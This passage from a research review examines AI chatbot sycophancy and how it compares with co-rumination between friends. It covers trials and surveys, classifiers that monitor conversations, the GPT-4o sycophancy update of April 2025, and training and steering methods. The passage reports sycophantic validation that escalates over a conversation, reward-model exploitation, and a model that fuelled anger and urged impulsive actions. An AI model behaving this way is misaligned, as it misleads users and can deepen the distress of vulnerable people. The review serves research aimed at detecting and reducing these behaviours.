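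Uneven dropout weakens the trial's evidence. In the 14-day group, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group, which was offered a much smaller bonus. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the effect would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they weighted the data to account for dropout, but weighting can correct only for differences they measured.

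### Who turns to chatbots

It is hard to tell cause from effect in surveys of companion users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or disclosed a great deal. Such use may have harmed them, but people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they tended to have lower well-being anyway. More intensive use in general went with higher well-being, so counting hours alone would have missed the link between companionship use and lower well-being.

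In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers then followed Character.AI users for about a year. The first survey had 1,182 respondents and the second had 439. People who used chatbots intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Those who started with companionship as their main purpose later used them more intensively. This partly supports the prediction that closeness brings users back.

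The evidence that use lowered well-being is weaker. Early use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later once the researchers controlled for initial well-being and later use. They did find small indirect links, in that early users tended to still be users a year later, and those who were spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the second survey measured use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so the low well-being may have come first. Almost two thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey.

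More frequent surveys can show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection.

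In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots "very intuitive" and the reverse effect more surprising. The reverse effect is also less certain, since it appeared on only one of the two measures and the analysis was exploratory. If both effects are real, they form a loop like the one Rose proposed for friends. The loop would not require sycophancy, though, and the surveys didn't record what the chatbots wrote.

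### Depressive symptoms

In studies of friends, the main harm linked to co-rumination is depressive symptoms. The longer studies of chatbot users have mostly measured something else.

| Study | Nearest outcome to depressive symptoms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Emotional well-being | No difference between the three chatbots |
| Fang and colleagues, four-week trial | Loneliness | No effect of assigned conditions; heavier users lonelier |
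| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | Emotional state | No significant change |
| Suh and colleagues, one-year follow-up | Loneliness | No significant difference after correction |
| Zhang and colleagues, one-year panel | General well-being | No direct link with earlier use |
| Folk and Dunn, one-year panel | Loneliness | Higher after increased use on one of two measures |

None of these studies reports a separate result for depressive symptoms. Loneliness often accompanies depression, but the difference matters for co-rumination because two friends who brood together every evening may be depressed without being lonely.

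Surveys have measured depression more directly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety and depression, including a 2026 survey of American adults by Perlis and colleagues. They add that it is unclear which causes which. Distressed people may seek out chatbots, and a survey would record them as depressed users even if the conversations helped.

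People may turn to chatbots because they already tend to ruminate. Suh and colleagues cite research that found more problematic chatbot use among socially anxious people, and loneliness and rumination statistically accounted for part of the link. On this view, Mia was already brooding about Hannah and chose to talk to a chatbot that would go along with it. To tell this apart from an effect of the chatbot, researchers would have to measure rumination before people start using one.

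The trials that do report effects on depression tested a different kind of chatbot, designed for clinical use. In the research that Suh and colleagues summarise, these programs reduced depression and psychological distress, although their long-term effects remain uncertain. These results show that people can talk regularly to a chatbot about their troubles without becoming more depressed. They don't show that an ordinary chatbot is equally safe, because a program that takes users through a structured course doesn't let them spend the session going over the same problem.

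*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which companion chatbots improved users' mental health but could harm their relationships with other people. Similarly, people in the three-week trial felt better after each conversation but were less satisfied with their friends. In surveys, by contrast, co-rumination is associated with better friendships and worse mood. However, the friendship that improves is the one in which the talk takes place. The equivalent for a chatbot user is the relationship with the chatbot, which did improve.

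### Effect sizes for chatbots and for friends

Studies of friends mostly report correlations, while the chatbot trials report differences between groups. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula converts one into the other:

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

The drop in social satisfaction (*d* = 0.20) then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10, and the narrower gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot (*d* = 0.25) to 0.12. The extra understanding and care that people reported after one sycophantic conversation (*d* = 0.54) corresponds to 0.26. Among friends, co-rumination correlates at about 0.13 with depressive symptoms and 0.42 with relationship quality. For both chatbots and friends, the correlation with closeness is larger than the correlations with harmful outcomes.

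The figures are not directly comparable. The correlation among friends covers the whole range from pairs who never dwell on problems to pairs who do little else, and it may reflect years of habit, while the trial compared two settings of one chatbot over 12 conversations. The correlation among friends also includes any effect of unhappiness on how friends talk, whereas random assignment removes that influence from the trial. The trial's outcome, lower satisfaction with one's social life, is also milder than depression. The trial's correlation of 0.10 is therefore better evidence of harm than the survey's 0.13, but the harm is less serious.

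The fairest comparison is between experiments. In the study by Tudder's team, friends told to co-ruminate found the conversation more stressful than friends who talked naturally, by about half a standard deviation. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better afterwards than those who talked to the neutral one. Because agreement and dwelling had opposite immediate effects, there is good reason to treat a sycophantic chatbot as a co-ruminating friend only if it also keeps the user dwelling on the problem.

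The trial found no difference in emotional well-being after three weeks, which counts against the idea that sycophancy lowers mood in that time as much as the figure for friends would suggest. That figure, a correlation of 0.13, corresponds to a *d* of about 0.26. If the trial's four groups were equal in size, each had about 340 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups would detect a difference that large more than nine times in ten. It would detect one half as large only about four times in ten. The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect or one that takes months to appear.

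## Detecting harmful agreement across a whole conversation

In the invented conversation below, a chatbot gives Mia six replies that seem hard to fault. One grader reads each reply on its own and asks whether it makes a false claim, flatters Mia or takes her side without grounds. Another grader follows the conversation in order and asks at each turn what has changed since the one before.

| Turn | What happens | Reply alone | Path |
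|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mia describes the quarrel. The chatbot sympathises and asks how it began. | Pass | New problem |
| 2 | She explains. It says her hurt makes sense and asks what bothers her most. | Pass | New information |
| 3 | She asks about the full stop after "Fine". It says this could mean annoyance or nothing, and asks which feels truer. | Pass | Nothing new |
| 4 | She picks annoyance. It says that would hurt and asks what she is afraid of. | Pass | Same message, first disaster |
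| 5 | She fears losing the whole group. It says nobody can know that yet and asks who might side with Hannah. | Pass | Same message, bigger disaster |
| 6 | She feels sick and has reread "Fine". It says that waiting is hard and asks what the word brings up for her. | Pass | Back to turn 3, more upset |

Each of the chatbot's six replies passes when graded on its own. Yet Mia has added no facts since turn 2, her fear has grown, and every reply has ended with a question. Neither Mia nor the chatbot has suggested talking to Hannah or wondered what sort of day Hannah was having. A grader who follows how the conversation develops could notice this, and could also pass an equally long and warm conversation that went differently. For example, if the chatbot had asked in turn 4 whether Hannah was upset about something else, Mia might have remembered that Hannah had just failed a test.

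Even plain sycophancy is hard to recognise from one reply. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 30 times whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad. When a model's verdict was steady, they asked again as a user who preferred the opposite, and counted a switch of sides as sycophantic. Their detectors saw only the reply. Given one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic reply, the best detector, which had been trained on such replies, picked out the sycophantic one about 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two small language models without that training scored 59 and 54 percent. The researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference, so real replies may contain more clues. But a reply is sycophantic here because the model would otherwise have given a different answer,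 and the reply doesn't contain that answer.

Experts also disagree about single cases. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites research in which 94.3 percent of experts agreed that AI sycophancy is a problem, but their ratings of individual cases barely matched (an agreement score of 0.184, where 1 is full agreement).

### Signs taken from the studies of friends

We could count five things in a conversation, based on the features of co-rumination described in research on friends. Nobody has tested whether these counts predict harm in chatbot users.

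| Sign | What to count | Existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| The same problem returns | Turns that revisit a point without a new fact or reason | Partial |
| Bad feeling grows | Rise in distress across the user's messages | Yes |
| Speculation about disasters | Feared outcomes, and who raised each one | Partial |
| Prompts to keep going | Replies that ask for more of the same | None found |
| No way out | Turns since anyone raised a next step or another person's view | Partial |

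Feeling is the easiest to measure. Anthropic already compares the tone of users' first and last messages. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), which links the donated chats of 766 people to a depression questionnaire, counts first-person pronouns and absolutist words such as "always" and "never". *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, scored rumination in participants' language. Its researchers also read 30 whole sessions because counts can't show how a conversation unfolds.

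Some tools built for other purposes would help with the remaining signs. Pulipaka and colleagues used a grader with one rule for users who merely insist and another for users who bring new evidence. They used these rules to judge whether the model was right to change its answer, but the same distinction would show whether Mia's fourth question about the full stop adds anything. Kwok and colleagues label whether each reply accepts the user's framing and track the labels from turn to turn, which covers part of the last sign.

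Graders should not weight the signs equally, because only dwelling on bad feelings was associated with symptoms in Rose's recordings of friends, and students who got stuck on the state space grids felt no worse afterwards. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of harm, but it is stronger evidence when the user also grows more upset. Graders should also score the user and the chatbot separately, because a user's distress can rise for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's replies. For example, Mia may become more upset in turn 6 because Hannah has just posted a photo without her.

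### A detector for emotional overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to detect a related pattern, emotional overreliance on companion chatbots. It defines this as reliance that becomes intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. The paper lists 14 behaviours, drawn from earlier research, that may indicate overreliance, such as trusting the chatbot's advice on personal matters, letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified, calling it irreplaceable, and panicking at the thought of losing it. A separate list has 35 harms, such as sadness, lost confidence and isolation, which count only if the transcript ties them to the chatbot.

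The researchers used 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. Three to five people labelled each conversation message by message, keeping a label if most of them accepted it. Their agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median of 0.73 out of 1 for the 14 behaviours. At least one behaviour appeared in 63 percent of the conversations, but in only 10 percent of the users' messages. Harms appeared in 12 conversations (10.5 percent).

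The 63 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common of the 14 behaviours, with more than a third of all instances, is sharing one's private life. The paper's example is a user who says their parents have been fighting, and Mia's first message about Hannah would also count. The link between overreliance and harm is also partly a matter of definition, since the behaviours include "emotional dependence" and the harms include "dependency".

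The researchers then used three openly available language models to detect each behaviour. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged cases that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard, which included an F1 of 0.70 or more. The best F1 was 0.70 for detecting when users treated the chatbot as a real companion, and 0.93 for detecting when they deferred to its judgement about their feelings. The researchers chose the best of many set-ups using the same data they scored them on, so scores on new conversations would probably be lower.

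No set-up detected any case of the remaining two behaviours, returning compulsively (only one example in the sample) and no longer needing to talk to other people (only five). Both matter a great deal for co-rumination, which is thought to bring people back for more. Both may also be hard to see in a transcript, since someone who has stopped calling her friends might not mention it.

The detectors also measure only the user's behaviour, so they don't show whether the chatbot was flattering Mia or challenging her. They use up to five turns on either side of each message, and a live monitor would not yet have the later turns. Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety systems should respond to behaviours that recur and combine, rather than to isolated ones. That is a path measure, but they did not build a detector for it.

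### Classifiers and monitors on live conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did rate whole conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that The Decoder reported on. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". The scale closest to Mia's case measures the potential to distort a user's view of reality. A rating is mild if the chatbot let a small error pass, moderate if it validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or made something up.

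About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had a severe rating on this scale. But roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three main scales. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking, as Mia's are, and the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation.

Most of the patterns the researchers found in the flagged conversations escalated, for example by spreading to more beliefs as the conversation went on. This is some of the best evidence of escalation in everyday use, but it covers only conversations that the classifier flagged, and escalating conversations may be easier to flag. More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a moderate conversation as severe counts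 as agreement.

Anthropic's 9 percent figure for sycophancy in personal guidance comes from an automated grader. Anthropic checked only a small subset of the grader's verdicts by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share.

OpenAI monitors ChatGPT for a narrower set of dangers. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users each week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. That would be 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite. Clinicians who rated replies to users in distress agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, so an automatic grader has no firm standard to match.

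Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In the company's own tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They are limited to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover someone who goes over the same quarrel every night.

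### Whether users notice

Monitors would matter less if users noticed harmful agreement themselves, and some do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users spotted sycophancy from stock praise, tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas, or put the same question to a rival model. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT supplied illness figures without question and then made things worse with offers that began "do you want me to". None of the classifiers above counts such prompts to keep going. But the researchers searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so they mostly found people who had already noticed it.

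In experiments, people notice much less. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7 percent of comments and the other version in 8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on technical problems were "largely unobservant" of sycophancy's effect. One got a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own uninformed questions. Another rated the less sycophantic version unreliable because it contradicted their mistaken theory.

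People seem to notice disagreement more than agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. People rated the version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of two versions instructed to be sycophantic, even though the most sycophantic one kept to the truth under pressure in only 8.7 percent of test questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

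Telling people about sycophancy doesn't seem to protect them much either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but they felt just as well understood as people who saw no banner, about as much in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends. The simulated user who learned to discount flattery in the delusional-spiral model did better than these people. However, the banner was general, and the experiment didn't test messages about a person's own conversation, such as a note that they had come back to the same point four times.

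### False alarms

Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, close to the rate of severe distortion in the Claude data. A detector catches 90 percent of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
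| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, so about 98 percent are false. This happens because harmless conversations are so common, not because the detector is bad. The 5 percent of them that it flags by mistake far outnumber the 90 real cases.

The overreliance detectors face the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. The best detector reached an F1 of 0.91 for trust in the chatbot's personal advice, but such trust naturally appeared in only 201 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.6 percent. If the detector found 91 percent of cases in the test sets and 91 percent of its alarms there were right, about 60 percent of its alarms would be wrong at the natural rate. The true figure may be lower, because the test sets contained unusually many near misses.

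Developers can cut false alarms by narrowing the search. If they ran the detector from the table only on relationship conversations and looked for the moderate problems that affect about 8 percent of them, roughly 60 percent of the alarms would be correct. They could also wait for a second alarm in another conversation, but that helps less than it might seem to, because a user who writes dramatically will set off the detector every time.

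In the worked example there are about 55 false alarms for every true one. Responding to every alarm does more good than harm only if the response helps a user in trouble more than 55 times as much as it bothers a user who is fine. Pointing out that the conversation keeps returning to one message and asking Mia what she would like to do next could well meet that condition. Blocking the chat or alerting her parents almost certainly would not. Nguyen and colleagues likewise argue that stronger interventions need stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

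Gentle responses can still hurt. After her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, one woman in the data wrote that she was starting to hate herself and could not afford one. Suggesting that Mia talk to Priya would be just as unwelcome on a night when Mia has fallen out with Priya too.

### Helpful and harmful closeness

The hardest mistake to avoid is treating closeness itself as harmful. To illustrate dependency, Nguyen and colleagues quote a user who thanked her chatbot because talking had brought her some relief. Mia might say the same to Priya after a good conversation. Treating the chatbot as a real companion was the most widespread of their 14 behaviours, appearing in 58 of the 72 conversations that contained any of them. It was also the hardest to detect reliably of the 12 they could detect. They say this behaviour means little unless it recurs alongside dependence, deference or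 distress.

Existing measures of sycophancy can have the same flaw. Pulipaka and colleagues note that ELEPHANT, a widely used test of social sycophancy, scores acknowledgement of a user's feelings as part of sycophancy, so deserved warmth can count as a failure. A monitor built on it would push chatbots towards coldness. Among friends, closeness goes with both support and brooding, so a grader can't use it to tell which is happening.

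What happens after the chat would be better evidence. If Mia feels close to the chatbot, sleeps, and speaks to Hannah the next day, the closeness did no visible damage. If she puts off speaking to Hannah for a third week and has stopped telling Priya anything, the closeness may have done damage. A transcript seldom records either outcome, so a developer would have to ask users now and then how they are and whom they have talked to.

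### The privacy cost

A system can detect rehashing over weeks only if it links one evening's conversation to the next. That means keeping a record of someone's most private worries, and of people like Hannah, who never agreed to be in it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could reuse such records to personalise the chatbot or keep people using it. Giving the records to the model that writes the replies could also make it more agreeable, since Jain's team found that a stored profile of the user had this effect on most models.

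A system could store only a count of the evenings a topic has come up and whether distress rose each time, rather than a full transcript. It could delete this record after a month and show it to the user on request. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own machines, without sending the conversations to an outside company, which suggests that much of the analysis could happen locally. But a parent or partner who picks up the phone could still learn from the record that the user has been upset about the same thing on 19 of the past 30 nights.

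## Training models to stop agreement from escalating

Monitoring catches harmful agreement only after it has begun. Training could make it rarer, but the right kind of training depends on how models come to agree too much, and researchers disagree about how that happens.

### What ratings reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* provides the main early evidence that ratings encourage sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared, using 23 features such as which reply was more truthful. They estimated how much each feature improved a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

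The researchers also examined the preference model that helped train Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time.

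Newer data suggest that the preference for agreeable replies depends heavily on who the raters are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set of ratings, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The sets differed sharply on moral and interpersonal claims in which the user was wrong, the kind of case closest to a quarrel. On these claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators in the third set, which researchers had designed to capture diverse values across five countries, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points.

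Even a weak preference can change a model a great deal. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over an equally good alternative 60 percent of the time, so that its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical description of preference training, the model's odds of giving that reply become:

final odds = starting odds × 1.5^(1/*β*)

The number *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A model that agrees half the time before training ends up agreeing 60 percent of the time if *β* is 1, 69 percent if it is 0.5 and 98 percent if it is 0.1. These figures describe an extreme case, because the formula assumes that training runs to completion and that the replies differ only in whether they agree. In the 2023 experiments, training against the Claude 2 preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

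Many developers now replace some human ratings with an AI judge that follows written criteria, but these criteria can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee's team asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 values. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value, and the gap widened during training. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results. Still, a developer who simply rewards "support" may get more agreement than intended.

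### Agreement that comes before the ratings

Preference training, which uses ratings, comes after two other stages of a model's development. A base model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It then learns to imitate example conversations in supervised fine-tuning.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Running three sycophancy tests on each model gave nine comparisons. In every one, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92 percent of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

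On ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, the three models averaged 47 percent as base models, 78 percent after fine-tuning and 79 percent after preference training. The increase seems to come mainly from the example conversations used in fine-tuning. Some of it may be models learning ordinary kindness, because ELEPHANT counts acknowledging a user's feelings as part of sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user later objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often than its base model.

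The two studies appear to conflict, because Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers *more* often than the same models did after further training. The results may differ because Yang's team used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, with justifications and citations, while Yao's used only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Someone like Mia, who insists without adding anything, is closer to the case Yao's team tested. If Yao's result holds in longer conversations, later training teaches models to give way to her.

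Neither study rules out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. A preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should remove any learned in earlier training stages, but according to the 2023 paper, the Claude 2 preference model did not. To reduce agreement, developers probably have to change both the example conversations and the ratings.

### A cost that arrives weeks later

Better raters would still miss any harm that appears after they give their rating. Suppose Mia talks to a chatbot about her quarrel with Hannah on 20 evenings. The chatbot can agree with her and dwell on the quarrel, or comfort her and suggest something to do.

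| Reply | Rating each evening | Effect on lasting distress each evening | Total rating | Total effect on distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and dwells | 8 | +0.2 | 160 | +4 |
| Comforts and suggests a step | 7 | −0.1 | 140 | −2 |

A system that learns only from ratings will choose the first reply every evening. The second reply is rated 20 points lower but leaves Mia 6 points less distressed. To prefer it, the developer has to count each point of lasting distress as more than 3.3 rating points (20 ÷ 6). The developer must choose this weight because it can't be learned from the ratings.

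Measuring the delayed effect is also hard. If Mia reports more distress after a month, nobody can tell which of 20 conversations contributed, or whether she is upset about an exam. A developer could randomly assign users to one of two trained versions of the model and compare the groups a month later. This would show which version was better but not which replies caused the difference.

The distress figures in the table are assumptions, and no trial has yet found that agreement makes people more distressed over weeks. The closest evidence comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim's team, in which people felt better after each sycophantic conversation but reported lower satisfaction with their social contact.

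### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Reinforcing negative emotions is close to what a co-ruminating friend does.

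The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

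The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

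OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction would be a better measure than a click after one reply, but someone can be satisfied with a chatbot for months while seeing less of their friends.

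OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let personality problems block a launch. Its later steps include the estimates of emotional attachment and the safety summaries. Pulipaka's team still found sycophancy when it tested late-2026 models.

### Changing the ratings and the reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a wider range of raters, checking how often a dataset rewards agreement with invalid claims, and rebalancing it before training. They did not train a model on rebalanced ratings, so the gain is unknown. The 2023 paper gives a rough idea of what a better judge could achieve. The researchers had a sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each misconception, then used different judges to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the replies chosen by the Claude 2 preference model were sycophantic, compared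 with about 25 percent of those chosen by a perfect judge of truth. However, the test covered only single replies, and no such judge exists for quarrels.

Developers also use models to write the replies that raters or judges compare. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that these "teacher" models can pass on a habit of agreeing even when the replies concern neutral subjects, so removing flattery from the data may not be enough to prevent it. The study measured the habit by challenging correct answers to 1,000 factual questions once each.

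Another approach changes the training procedure rather than the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction that stops preference training from increasing a model's agreement with users' opinions and otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what the training would have produced. This would block the amplification in the worked formula, but it would not help with a model that already agreed too much after fine-tuning, as the models Yang's team tested did.

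Scoring whole conversations could help prevent harm that builds up over many replies, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows that this depends on how the score is calculated. The researchers trained a model in conversations with a simulated user. A reward model scored each reply in light of the conversation so far, and the average of those scores was the reward for the whole conversation. The model exploited the same weaknesses in the reward model as it had when trained on single replies. Penalties that changed during training helped in both settings.

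In Mia's case, averaging 20 high ratings would still give a high rating, so a conversation-level reward needs to include something that no single reply shows, such as whether she returned to the same message without learning anything new, or how she was a week later.

### Training on longer conversations

Developers can use simulated users to generate as many long training conversations as they need, but simulated users may not behave like real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that real users gradually became more sycophantic towards the model, with the user's and model's sycophancy rising together. Simulated users became highly sycophantic as soon as they had a reply to respond to, and when their sycophancy rose further, the model reduced its own at the next turn. A model trained only on such simulated conversations might get no training in resisting the mutual escalation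 that occurs with people.

Training a model to score well on long conversations could also make it stubborn. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tests its training method on five-turn conversations by measuring how soon and how often a model changes its answer. The paper warns that a model that never changed its answer would score well on two of the three kinds of question. A chatbot trained for a high score could therefore keep telling Mia that Hannah was hostile after Mia had learnt otherwise.

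In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for better training methods for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results as they went. For sycophancy, the agents worked with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

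In 98 percent of the agents' sycophancy methods, the small model wrote non-sycophantic answers itself and was then trained on them. In comparison runs, the agents' full set-up closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The model trained with the best-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, in which a user repeatedly presses a false assumption. The researchers then had another model hold open-ended conversations of one, three and five turns with the trained models. Across the ten failures, models trained with the agents' methods did better than untrained models at almost every length.

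Success on short tests may not carry over to real, longer conversations. When the researchers required the agents to find more original methods, the winning method for reducing sycophancy scored higher on the tests it was optimised for, but it was barely better than no training in the open-ended conversations. Five turns is also short compared with an evening of talking about Hannah, let alone 20 evenings.

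The approach may work on larger models too. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

### Steering and memory

Developers can also reduce sycophancy while a model is running, without retraining it. In activation steering, they find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies agreement and weaken it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers take 100 questions that contain a user's mistaken belief and run an agreeing and a truthful answer to each through the model. The average difference in activity between the two sets of answers gives a direction that represents sycophancy. Subtracting a multiple of this direction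 as the model writes should make it less sycophantic, and adding one should make it more so. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) instead uses existing directions for roles the model can play, and reports that they rival directions made specifically for sycophancy.

*Beacon* (2025) tested single replies and found that steering greatly reduced errors in which the model put emotional validation ahead of sound reasoning. Only two of the 11 remaining errors were of this kind. But a larger share of the remaining errors were hedged, meaning that the model went along with the user's framing in more cautious language. A steered chatbot might stop telling Mia that Hannah was cruel and start telling her that she could well be right to worry. That would be only a small improvement if the harm comes from dwelling on the problem.

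Clearer measurements support limiting memory. Bhattacharjee's team gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the match between profile and user seems to matter. When a long stretch of technical text separated the profile from the question, the profile added only 3.9 points.

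A developer could therefore withhold the profile when a user asks for a judgement and supply it when they want a recipe. This could remove at most the increase the profile causes. The experiment scored one reply per question and used invented users, so it doesn't show how the effect develops over weeks. Withholding everything would also stop the chatbot from detecting repetition.

### Replacing one reply

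Rewriting a single chatbot reply at the right moment can change the rest of the conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression, psychosis or a fear of abandonment. A model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10, and the ratings tended to rise as conversations went on.

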